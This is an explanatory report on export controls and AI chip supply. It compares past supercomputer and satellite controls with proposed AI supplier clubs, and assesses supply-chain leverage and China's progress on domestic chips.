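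In 1994 the two governments raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS, and in 1996 the United States replaced it with different limits for different groups of countries. For one group of about 50 countries, including India, China and Russia, exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By 2002 the limit for that group was 190,000. The controlled level had risen almost a thousandfold in eleven years, though the figures aren't exactly comparable because the rules had changed in other ways.

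Governments raised the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. Supercomputers in the 1980s were rare machines with specially designed processors, and officials could keep track of every one. By the mid-1990s mass-produced microprocessors were catching up, and many companies sold them through dealers who did not know where the chips ended up. Buyers could also link cheap machines together. In 1994 NASA researchers built a cluster from 16 off-the-shelf computers, and the method soon spread to universities around the world. By 1999 an Apple desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the controls, which the company made fun of in its advertising. Congress had meanwhile required the president to wait 180 days before a higher limit took effect, long enough for another generation of chips to approach the old limit.

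### India, the Cray and PARAM

India's experience gives some idea of how long the arrangement delayed buyers. In the mid-1980s the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors. Washington was concerned about India's nuclear programme and would not approve the sale. After long negotiations, the United States allowed a smaller, single-processor model for weather forecasting in New Delhi, under security conditions. It arrived in 1988.

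That same year the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, in Pune, to build a supercomputer in India. The centre presented the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Fully configured, it had a peak speed of about a billion operations a second, in the same range as the refused Cray. It divided the work among many slower processors, so programmers had to rewrite their software to benefit, and many programs ran well below the peak.

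The embargo led India to create an institution that still builds supercomputers, so people often say it backfired. But India had replaced the American computer while still relying on imported chips. PARAM used transputers, chips designed for parallel work by the British company Inmos, and a later PARAM used American processors. A control on the chips themselves, if Britain had agreed to it, would have been much harder to get around. The refusal delayed India by perhaps three or four years and did not prevent its nuclear tests in 1998, though India had already tested a device in 1974 without a supercomputer.

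### Satellites

In the satellite case, the United States acted without a club. American companies had helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets, and Congress concluded that China might have learned things useful for its missiles. It moved commercial satellites and their components onto the US Munitions List, the control list for weapons, effective March 1999. A European satellite with even one listed American part then needed US permission to be launched in China, and in practice Washington didn't grant it.

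American manufacturers' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from around 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% by the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. Exporters blamed the controls, but the fall also coincided with a slump in telecommunications and the rise of larger European competitors, so the controls can't account for all of it.

The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded to the controls by developing satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 onwards. But in 2013 Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the range after it emerged that American suppliers had sold it controlled components without the right classification. By then Congress had allowed the president to relax the controls. Most commercial satellites left the Munitions List in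 2014, although the ban on launching them from China remained.

For about six years, the rule kept nearly all Western-built communications satellites off Chinese rockets. China still improved its rockets and built its own satellites, and much of the business American companies lost went to allies who could make nearly the same product.

### Delay and prevention

None of these cases gives good evidence that export controls alone permanently kept a determined state from a technology. The evidence that they caused delay is better, though it comes mostly from individual histories and not from the statistics. The delay was longest where few countries could make the item and making it required skills that were hard to copy. It shrank once someone outside the arrangement could sell an adequate substitute. It also depended on which stage of production the suppliers controlled. India could assemble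 a supercomputer within a few years because the chips were for sale, while European satellite makers never fully stopped relying on American parts.

The value of a delay depends on whether the technology keeps improving. A centrifuge designed in the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so a state that takes fifteen years to build one still gets what it wanted, whereas a computer that arrives fifteen years late is obsolete. If suppliers keep the best machines out of reach year after year, the buyer stays behind even while its own machines improve, as the Soviet Union did. But the suppliers have to keep revising the control list, because a fixed performance limit will eventually cover ordinary office computers. Meanwhile, the buyer will acquire enough computing power for older tasks, such as designing a nuclear weapon.

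## What AI supplier clubs have been proposed?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so a buyer can improve its chances of supply by admitting inspectors. Most proposals for an AI club borrow this idea by making a state's access to chips depend on whether it regulates its AI developers. The proposals differ on who may join, who judges whether a buyer qualifies, and what a buyer loses by breaking its commitments.

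### Chips in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a club with three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in their own territory. They would share its benefits, especially with poorer members, partly to compensate states for the burden of regulating. They would also coordinate their exports so that outsiders couldn't undercut the other two commitments, for instance by using lax rules to attract developers.

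The United States and its democratic allies would start the club because they dominate the supply chain, but most states willing to accept the commitments could join. O'Keefe suggests that regulators begin by having frontier models tested for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Models without such capabilities would fall outside the club's rules. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. In return for their commitments, poorer members might receive subsidised use of frontier models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants these members to help write the terms from the start.

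The export side could at first closely resemble CoCom, with added procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Its control list would begin with AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could grow to include large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A central organisation would publish safety standards, which members would write into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses.

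A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. But O'Keefe, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar, sets out no procedure for expulsion, so it is unclear whether a single friendly government could block an offender's expulsion.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes separate institutions for setting standards and refusing exports. An International AI Agency would write the standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield models this restriction on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on nuclear supply. Members could reconsider a refusal if the state later complied.

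Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Companies document every transfer, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check a random sample.
3. Members require security features on the chips. A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a coded signal, or stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permission.
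4. Members refuse advanced chips to states outside the agency.

The first three phases are ordinary export enforcement, and the United States and its allies would have reason to carry them out even if the agency were never created. Belfield regards this as an advantage, because tighter controls preserve the option of using them for the agency later. But governments could stop after the third phase, leaving a better-enforced embargo and no way for a compliant outsider to join.

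Belfield argues that the threat of refusal should work because chips are hard to stockpile, and a company that can't buy the next generation soon falls behind. The first weakness Belfield lists is that refusal creates incentives to smuggle chips, make them domestically, or find training methods that need fewer of them, though Belfield replies that existing export controls already create the same incentives. Critics could also call the agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

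Belfield's last concern is that China might see the agreement as hostile, though it would offer China a route to advanced chips that the 2024 controls did not. That difference is smaller now that the United States reviews H200 sales to China case by case. The proposal also assumes that better models will keep requiring much more compute.

O'Keefe worries more about the club's own members. The plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be lenient with their own projects and national champions. A state could also take its share of chips and model weights and then leave the club. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and nobody knows whether inspectors can verify AI commitments at an acceptable cost. O'Keefe adds that funding could run short, that AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and that a successful Chinese chip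 industry would seriously weaken the club unless China were admitted.

### Whom the controls exclude

O'Keefe and Belfield treat states that don't regulate as the outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they don't describe a club with members and entry conditions. In their plan, governments would run their own licensing systems. Even rivals would have a reason to do so, since none of them wants terrorists to have advanced AI. A rival great power could keep its chips, but it would be restrained by the expectation that other states would sabotage any AI project they considered a threat to their survival.

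A seller of advanced chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with good records might earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, with help from tamper-evident cameras. They would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to prevent their resale. Offenders would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. These duties fall on companies, and the buyer's government wouldn't have to regulate AI.

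Hendrycks and colleagues concede that locks in a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, can't provide perfect security. They also call enforcing export controls, telling allies about suspicious shipments and verifiably disposing of old chips "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state, so the target of their controls is less clear than it first appears.

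Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop everyone from developing AI substantially smarter than humans until someone can show how to do it safely. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition built around the two main rivals, the United States and China, which would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states would join the agreement without necessarily gaining a seat on the council.

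Article VI of their draft sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales within and between member states, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-members. Even a member needs the council's consensus to receive chipmaking equipment, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A factory can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years an AI chip is useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a looser precaution for now, which is that governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime.

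Members would accept much heavier duties than under O'Keefe's or Belfield's plan. They would move every cluster with more computing power than about 16 H200s into declared facilities open to inspectors, and give two weeks' notice before transferring AI chips. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times that many. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Some AI research would become illegal. In return, members could buy chips and keep using existing models.

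If a member broke the agreement, the council could demand more monitoring, require it to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its data centres or attack them militarily. To withdraw, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters and chipmaking equipment.

Taiwan poses a problem for this design, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

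Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would have large drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new surveillance powers. The limits might not last, since the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

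### Conditions built into the chip

All these plans require someone to know what happens to a chip after its sale. Current export controls depend on this knowledge but don't provide it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With these controls alone, a government can't verify the end user later, detect diversion through a third country, or stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power.

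In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes closing part of this gap with hardware. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the viewpoint of countries that import their computing power. Under a "safety-conditioned export framework", manufacturers would fit chips with tamper-resistant modules that authorities could audit, and governments would allow wider sales of those chips in return. Export permission would then depend more on a chip's design and less on the buyer's nationality.

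Three initial rules would make training visible without forbidding any of it. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. Developers would have to tie the most capable models to registered copies, which would make secret duplication harder. Chips would check in with a licensing authority at regular intervals and lose some functions if they missed a check-in.

A multilateral body would negotiate the standards and audit disputed cases. Regional authorities, under organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur, would do much of the checking, so that importing countries would help run the system. Development banks could subsidise the first chips for public services such as health and education. An operator that broke the rules would have to correct the fault under closer monitoring or lose its certification. After serious or repeated violations, participating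 states could jointly impose export controls.

Gomes argues that constraints built into the hardware would bind even a hostile buyer. They would do so only as long as the module could withstand attack by a government that has the chip and plenty of time, and Gomes accepts that no such mechanism is invulnerable. Older chips without the modules will also stay in use for years, and the few companies that make advanced chips would have to cooperate. Most existing technology for shielding computations from a machine's owner works on ordinary processors and can't yet support the largest models.

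The objection Gomes discusses at most length is that governments could misuse the controls to watch legitimate research, hurt a competitor or cut off a country for political reasons. Gomes therefore proposes that several parties must authorise any shutdown, that independent auditors can read the logs, and that the rules expire unless members renew them.

### Denial or admission

A club that denies technology to a rival needs little organisation, because its members only have to agree on the target and what to control. But the target has a strong reason to develop substitutes and gains nothing by changing its behaviour. A communist state, for example, could not have escaped CoCom's controls by adopting better safety rules. A club that any compliant state may join gives outsiders a reason to comply, but its members have to be willing to supply a government they distrust once it meets the conditions.

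Belfield's plan would start from the American chip controls of 2022 and turn the first kind of club into the second. The conversion is incomplete, because Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

The proposals also differ in who decides whether a buyer qualifies. Under the licensing system of Hendrycks and colleagues, each exporting government decides for itself. In Belfield's plan, the agency decides and exporters act on its decision. This would make it harder for a government to supply a friend that doesn't comply or to refuse a competitor that does. It would also take time, because the Secure Chips Agreement couldn't refuse anyone on the agency's authority until the agency was able to judge buyers. The IAEA agreed its standard text for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than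 a decade after its founding.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more centralised supplier club, in which members share a list of restricted countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. It also warns that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

At the other extreme, *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote for Italy's G7 presidency, proposes a consortium that the G7 would support and any country could join. Owners of large clusters would report their location, capacity and users to a global registry, and the consortium would use the data to develop standards. A body that manages access to compute might follow. The registry resembles Belfield's first phase, but the proposal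 does not threaten to cut off supply to countries that stay out.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Controls against rogue actors | Draft superintelligence agreement | Safety-conditioned exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | US and democratic allies first; open to most states that accept the commitments | Chip-producing allies first; open to states that comply with the agency's standards | No formal membership | US and China first; open to all states | States in a multilateral body, with regional authorities |
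| What it controls | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; later perhaps cloud computing and weights | Most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | AI chips and key components | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, large training runs and some research | AI chips, through built-in modules |
| What a recipient must do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, control exports | Meet the agency's standards and track its chips | Identify the buyer and report transfers | Declare clusters, obey training limits, ban some research | Keep the modules working and report on time |
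| What it gets | Chips, access to models and other aid | Chips in large quantities | A licence, or an exemption for a good record | Chips, and use of existing AI | Wider access to chips, with subsidies for some |
| Who verifies | Central organisation, fellow members, intelligence services | International AI Agency | National export officers | Technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Regional authorities and a multilateral body |
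| What follows a breach | Possible expulsion and loss of supply | No further advanced chips until the state complies | Fines, prosecution or a ban on shipments | Sanctions, loss of hardware, force as a last resort | Closer monitoring, then loss of certification, then export controls |

### A Gulf state wants 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owned by a Gulf monarchy's investment fund orders 100,000 chips as fast as the H200. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's threshold for special scrutiny, in about a month. They would pass the draft superintelligence agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

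Under Chips for Peace, the state would first have to become a member, which might be impossible if the founders admitted only democracies. If it were eligible, it would need to show the other members that it had a law on frontier AI and a regulator able to monitor the new data centre. It would also need security rules against the theft of model weights, and export controls to keep chips and rented computing power from non-members. The central organisation's experts would inspect these arrangements, and other members would review them.

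The company's ownership would make this harder, because the regulator would need the power to overrule the state's own fund. The state might also have to pay into the programmes for poorer members, since it is rich and expects to gain from AI. O'Keefe sets no quota on chips and describes no separate review of individual orders. Once the state was a member in good standing, the American government would presumably license the 100,000 chips in the usual way.

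Under the Secure Chips Agreement, an importing state would have to satisfy the International AI Agency by passing rules that require companies to report large training runs in advance, assess their risks, protect model weights, and let outsiders test models before release. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective regulation of frontier AI and might resent limits on their supply.

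The agency would look at the company and its data centre as well as the law. Under an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, a body would certify whole jurisdictions instead. The state would also enter the chips in the registry and accept random audits. If the agency found it non-compliant, no member could export large quantities of chips to it. Belfield doesn't say how many chips count as a large quantity, so the company might try to split its order.

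Some of the necessary checks could start without either club. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. For this order, officials would want to know whether the chips were still in the declared data centre, who was really using them, and whether anyone was using them for prohibited work.

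Suppose the company later rents a third of its chips to a developer in a non-member state for an unreported training run. Under Chips for Peace, the other members could expel the Gulf state and stop supplying it. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the agency would find it non-compliant, and the members would refuse further large orders until it complied. In both cases the company would still have its 100,000 chips, which would remain useful for several years unless the suppliers had built in a way to switch them off.

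## How much leverage do the chip-producing states have over others?

The strength of a threat to stop supplying chips depends partly on how few companies make each part of an AI chip and which governments have authority over those companies.

### Who controls each step

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) compares market concentration across the chain, from minerals to finished models. The memory and cloud shares below come from newer sources. The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026, from *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the cloud shares are for the third quarter, from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

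| Step | Share of the largest suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, 86% | United States |
| Chip design software | Three companies, 74% | Mainly the United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |
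| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | South Korea, except Micron (United States) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | United States |

The fabrication figure comes from a 2021 study, so it predates TSMC's production in Arizona. The cloud figures include ordinary storage and computing as well as AI.

No state controls the whole supply chain, but the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control a step that a maker of advanced AI chips can't easily bypass. Their positions are also steadier than individual companies' positions. For example, SK hynix's share of memory revenue fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter, but Samsung's share rose by more, so South Korea's combined share increased from 79% to 83%.

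Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. That number is 1.2 for advanced packaging, 2.6 for high-bandwidth memory (using the newest market shares) and about seven for cloud computing.

Supporters of compute controls often contrast such numbers with the 6 to 59 manufacturers of each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Belfield repeats that range without a source. Sastry and colleagues credit a handbook, *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (Doyle 2019). The count may have begun with Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade* (Viski and Stewart 2018), by two of its members, describes a survey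 of the makers of 26 technologies useful to a nuclear weapons programme. The abstract doesn't give the range, so the connection is a guess. If it is right, the range describes a sample the researchers chose for variety, from simple commodities to precision parts, not every item on the list.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of scarcity. A secret centrifuge plant needs a limited number of machine tools and special parts, and even the smallest of 59 manufacturers might be able to supply them. Some of those manufacturers are outside the club, and King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) set out to count them. A large AI developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, more than a small outside supplier could provide. The number of independent sellers therefore matters most for nuclear goods, while the club's share of world output matters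 most for AI chips.

### What a buyer will accept

A recipient will accept a club's conditions when the value of access (V), minus the burden of the conditions (C), is greater than the value of its best alternative (A). The club's leverage is therefore V − A, the greatest burden it can impose before the recipient refuses. Market share alone is not enough to estimate that leverage.

Suppose imported chips are worth $10 billion a year to a state, and its best alternative is worth $7 billion. The state will accept conditions that cost it up to $3 billion. If a rival supplier then improves its chips so that the alternative is worth $9 billion, the limit falls to $1 billion. The club has lost two-thirds of its leverage, even if the state still buys every chip from it and market shares do not change.

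The value of access also depends on whether the buyer expects it to last. The American rule of January 2025 that listed model weights would also have capped AI chip exports to about 120 countries, but BIS soon dropped it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the rule showed other governments that the United States was able and willing to restrict their supply. It also warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. A buyer that fears being cut off anyway has less reason to make concessions for access.

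A state with no chip industry has only poor alternatives to imported chips, but access to them may also be of little value to it. Permission to buy 100,000 AI chips is worth little to a government that can't pay for them or supply the electricity to run them. Its companies can rent computing power or use models that foreign developers have released for public download. According to Akimitsu, Chinese models of this kind accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That is only one platform, but it suggests that users can make substantial use of AI without importing chips.

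Such a state might still join the club, because a promise to regulate frontier developers requires little of a country that has none. The club could therefore collect many signatures without much effect on the most dangerous projects. This helps make sense of the chips and other aid that O'Keefe's Chips for Peace would offer poorer members, since the aid would make membership more valuable to states that couldn't make much use of permission to buy chips alone.

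A rich buyer such as the United Arab Emirates has far more to gain. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Belfield expected the largest training run possible in 2030 to need about five gigawatts. No other supplier could easily fill an order of that size, so the United States could in principle ask for a lot in return, such as strict security, limits on who uses the chips, and inspections.

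But the United States also wants things from the Emirates. CNAS notes that American developers are short of electricity and face slow permitting, while some non-democratic countries have capital, energy and the ability to build quickly. Washington also wants to keep such countries from turning to Chinese technology. Refusing the sale would therefore have drawbacks for the United States, and the Emirates know it. When CNAS described the deal in July 2025, the two governments had announced the number of chips but were still working out the security measures. That order favours the Emirates, because Washington will find it harder to walk away over the terms after publicly committing to a quantity.

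China is the hardest case. Advanced chips would be very valuable to its AI companies, but the government has to weigh that against the risk of depending on a rival that might cut off supply in a crisis. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would make buying the chips less attractive still. China also has its own growing chip industry, an alternative that other buyers lack.

Beijing's response to the H200 offers some evidence of how much it values access to American chips. After the American policy change of January 2026, President Trump confirmed at a summit with Xi Jinping in May that approved Chinese companies could buy the chip. Yet Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers. China's leaders, unlike many of its companies, apparently did not think unlimited access was worth having, even though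 the offer didn't require China to regulate its AI developers. They might want a faster chip more, but faster chips are the hardware the club is most reluctant to sell.

The club may slow China's AI companies by denying them chips, even if the Chinese government concedes nothing. It has much less power to make China accept inspections or safety rules, because the government would have to prefer the club's terms to going without the chips.

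### New chips and chips already delivered

A club controls the supply of new chips, but not the chips that buyers already have, such as the Gulf company's 100,000 in the previous section's example. In a fast-growing market, however, existing chips soon become a small share of the total.

Suppose a state has 5% of the world's AI compute when chip deliveries to it stop, and everyone else's compute triples each year. If the state starts with 5 units and the others with 95, the others have 285 after one year and 855 after two. The state's 5 units are then about 0.6% of the total. With tripling, about two-thirds of the world's compute at any time is less than a year old, so a club that controls only new chips would soon cover most of the compute in use.

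Some measured growth rates are higher than the assumed tripling, and others are lower. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, or roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, the state's share would fall to about 0.3% after two years. But the compute used in single training runs can grow faster than the total stock of chips, because developers can use a larger part of their stock for each run.

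Spending on cloud services gives a lower figure. This spending rose by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, and Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at two to two and a half years. Together, these imply that the computing power customers buy roughly doubles each year, which would leave the state with 1.3% after two years. The estimate is rough because cloud spending covers much more than AI chips. In either case, the state loses at least 70% of its share within two years.

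The example assumes that the state gets no compute from anywhere else. In practice it might make its own chips, smuggle them in or rent computing power abroad. Even if it doubled its compute each year by these means while everyone else's tripled, its share would fall to about 2.3%. It might also have stockpiled chips before the cutoff.

More importantly, the state could still train better models than it could when the deliveries stopped, even as its share shrinks and it falls far behind the leaders. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If the state can use the improvements in method behind this trend, after two years its 5 units can do what would have taken 40 units at the start. As with the older supercomputer controls, a cutoff may keep a state from the frontier but not from a fixed dangerous ability, such as helping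 someone design a biological weapon.

World totals also don't show how each owner uses its chips. Most AI compute runs finished models for users, and the rest, which is used for training, is split among many companies. A government that used all its chips for one project could carry out a larger training run than its share of the world total suggests.

A seller's leverage also declines over time if its deliveries stay the same size. If the Emirates received 500,000 chips every year, stopping the second delivery would leave it with half the chips it had expected to have by then, while stopping the fifth would leave it with four-fifths. The loss would be greater in computing power, because newer chips are faster, but the seller's leverage would still decline. A seller that wants to keep its leverage would have to increase the deliveries, or start small and make most of the chips depend on the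 buyer's conduct.

### China's leverage over the suppliers

The chip-producing states depend on China for several minerals. According to Akimitsu, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chips. It also processes 93% of graphite and 90% of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. These shares are as high as those of ASML and TSMC in their own markets.

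Minerals make up so little of a chip's cost that a rise in their price hardly matters. Akimitsu shows that the percentage rise in a product's cost is roughly the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China's leverage therefore comes from its ability to withhold the minerals, much as a chip club's would come from withholding chips.

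China has used this leverage several times. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths, and in October it announced controls on five more. These rules also affected buyers in the European Union, which had not imposed the tariffs.

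In November 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States paused its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Mariani attributes the American pause to pressure over rare earths. The pause is the clearest concession on export controls that China has won through its minerals so far. The United States relaxed its policy on the H200 two months later, but Mariani describes that change as part of a generally transactional American approach, not as a concession in exchange for minerals.

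China gave up little leverage in return. The April licensing rules stayed in place, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a repeal. After the summit in May 2026, American officials said that China was keeping its promises on rare earth licences, but American buyers reported that licensing was slow. Slow licensing lets a government apply pressure without openly breaking an agreement.

Pressure over minerals has not, however, made Washington abandon its controls. In February 2026, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million to settle a case over unlicensed exports to China. The pressure may have more effect on the other members of a chip club. Mariani expects the European Union to become less willing to copy American controls that arise from disputes between Washington and Beijing, because Chinese retaliation also hurts European companies.

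Other countries could challenge China's hold on minerals. Akimitsu finds that, for minerals with reported reserves, deposits are more widely spread than refining. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have, but production of primary gallium outside China had ended by 2025. Other governments could pay for new plants, and the chemistry is much better known than extreme ultraviolet lithography, which took decades to develop. Until those plants are running, a club that refuses chips to China risks China refusing it the materials needed to make them.

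## How fast does that leverage shrink as other states learn to make chips?

A supplier club loses leverage as a buyer's best alternative improves, and China's best alternative is increasingly its own chip industry. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. To replace what it can no longer buy, China needs its own processors, high-bandwidth memory and, eventually, lithography machines. It has made much more progress on some of these than on others.

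### Processors

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. SMIC's best process in mass production is in the 7-nanometre class (smaller numbers mean denser transistors), which TSMC began producing in 2018. The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's process is half as dense as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and expects TSMC to keep this lead through 2030. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises the risk of faults.

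One defect can ruin a whole chip, and larger chips are more likely to contain one. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect density about 35% of 400-square-millimetre chips would work, and 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the two main pieces of silicon in its flagship from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each.

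That flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, but the first Ascend to approach the chip Nvidia released in late 2024 is due in late 2028. Huawei therefore stays three to four years behind. Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that the gap in speed grows from about 7 times now to 17.5 times next year, even though the lag in years stays the same.

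Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the top of the estimate's range. China's share of the compute in use is higher, because its companies also have Nvidia chips.

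The difference in value for money is smaller. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more when a finished model is answering users, so China can replace Nvidia more easily for running models than for training them.

The experience of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, fits this. When it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training for a later model, V4-Flash, as Baptista reported for Reuters. A Huawei-led team has also used at least 1,000 older Ascend chips for post-training, the stage that refines an already trained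 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the chips already handle large volumes of live user traffic. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a two-hour sample the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds, although requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. DeepSeek chose the sample, but the figures come from a real commercial service, which makes them better evidence than a laboratory test.

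### China's largest data centres

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the compute at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

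The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the upper end is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison matters most for the largest training runs, which need many chips in one place. China could be less far behind in total compute.

DeepSeek reportedly plans its own site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, that would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger today. It would also use half of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

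### Memory

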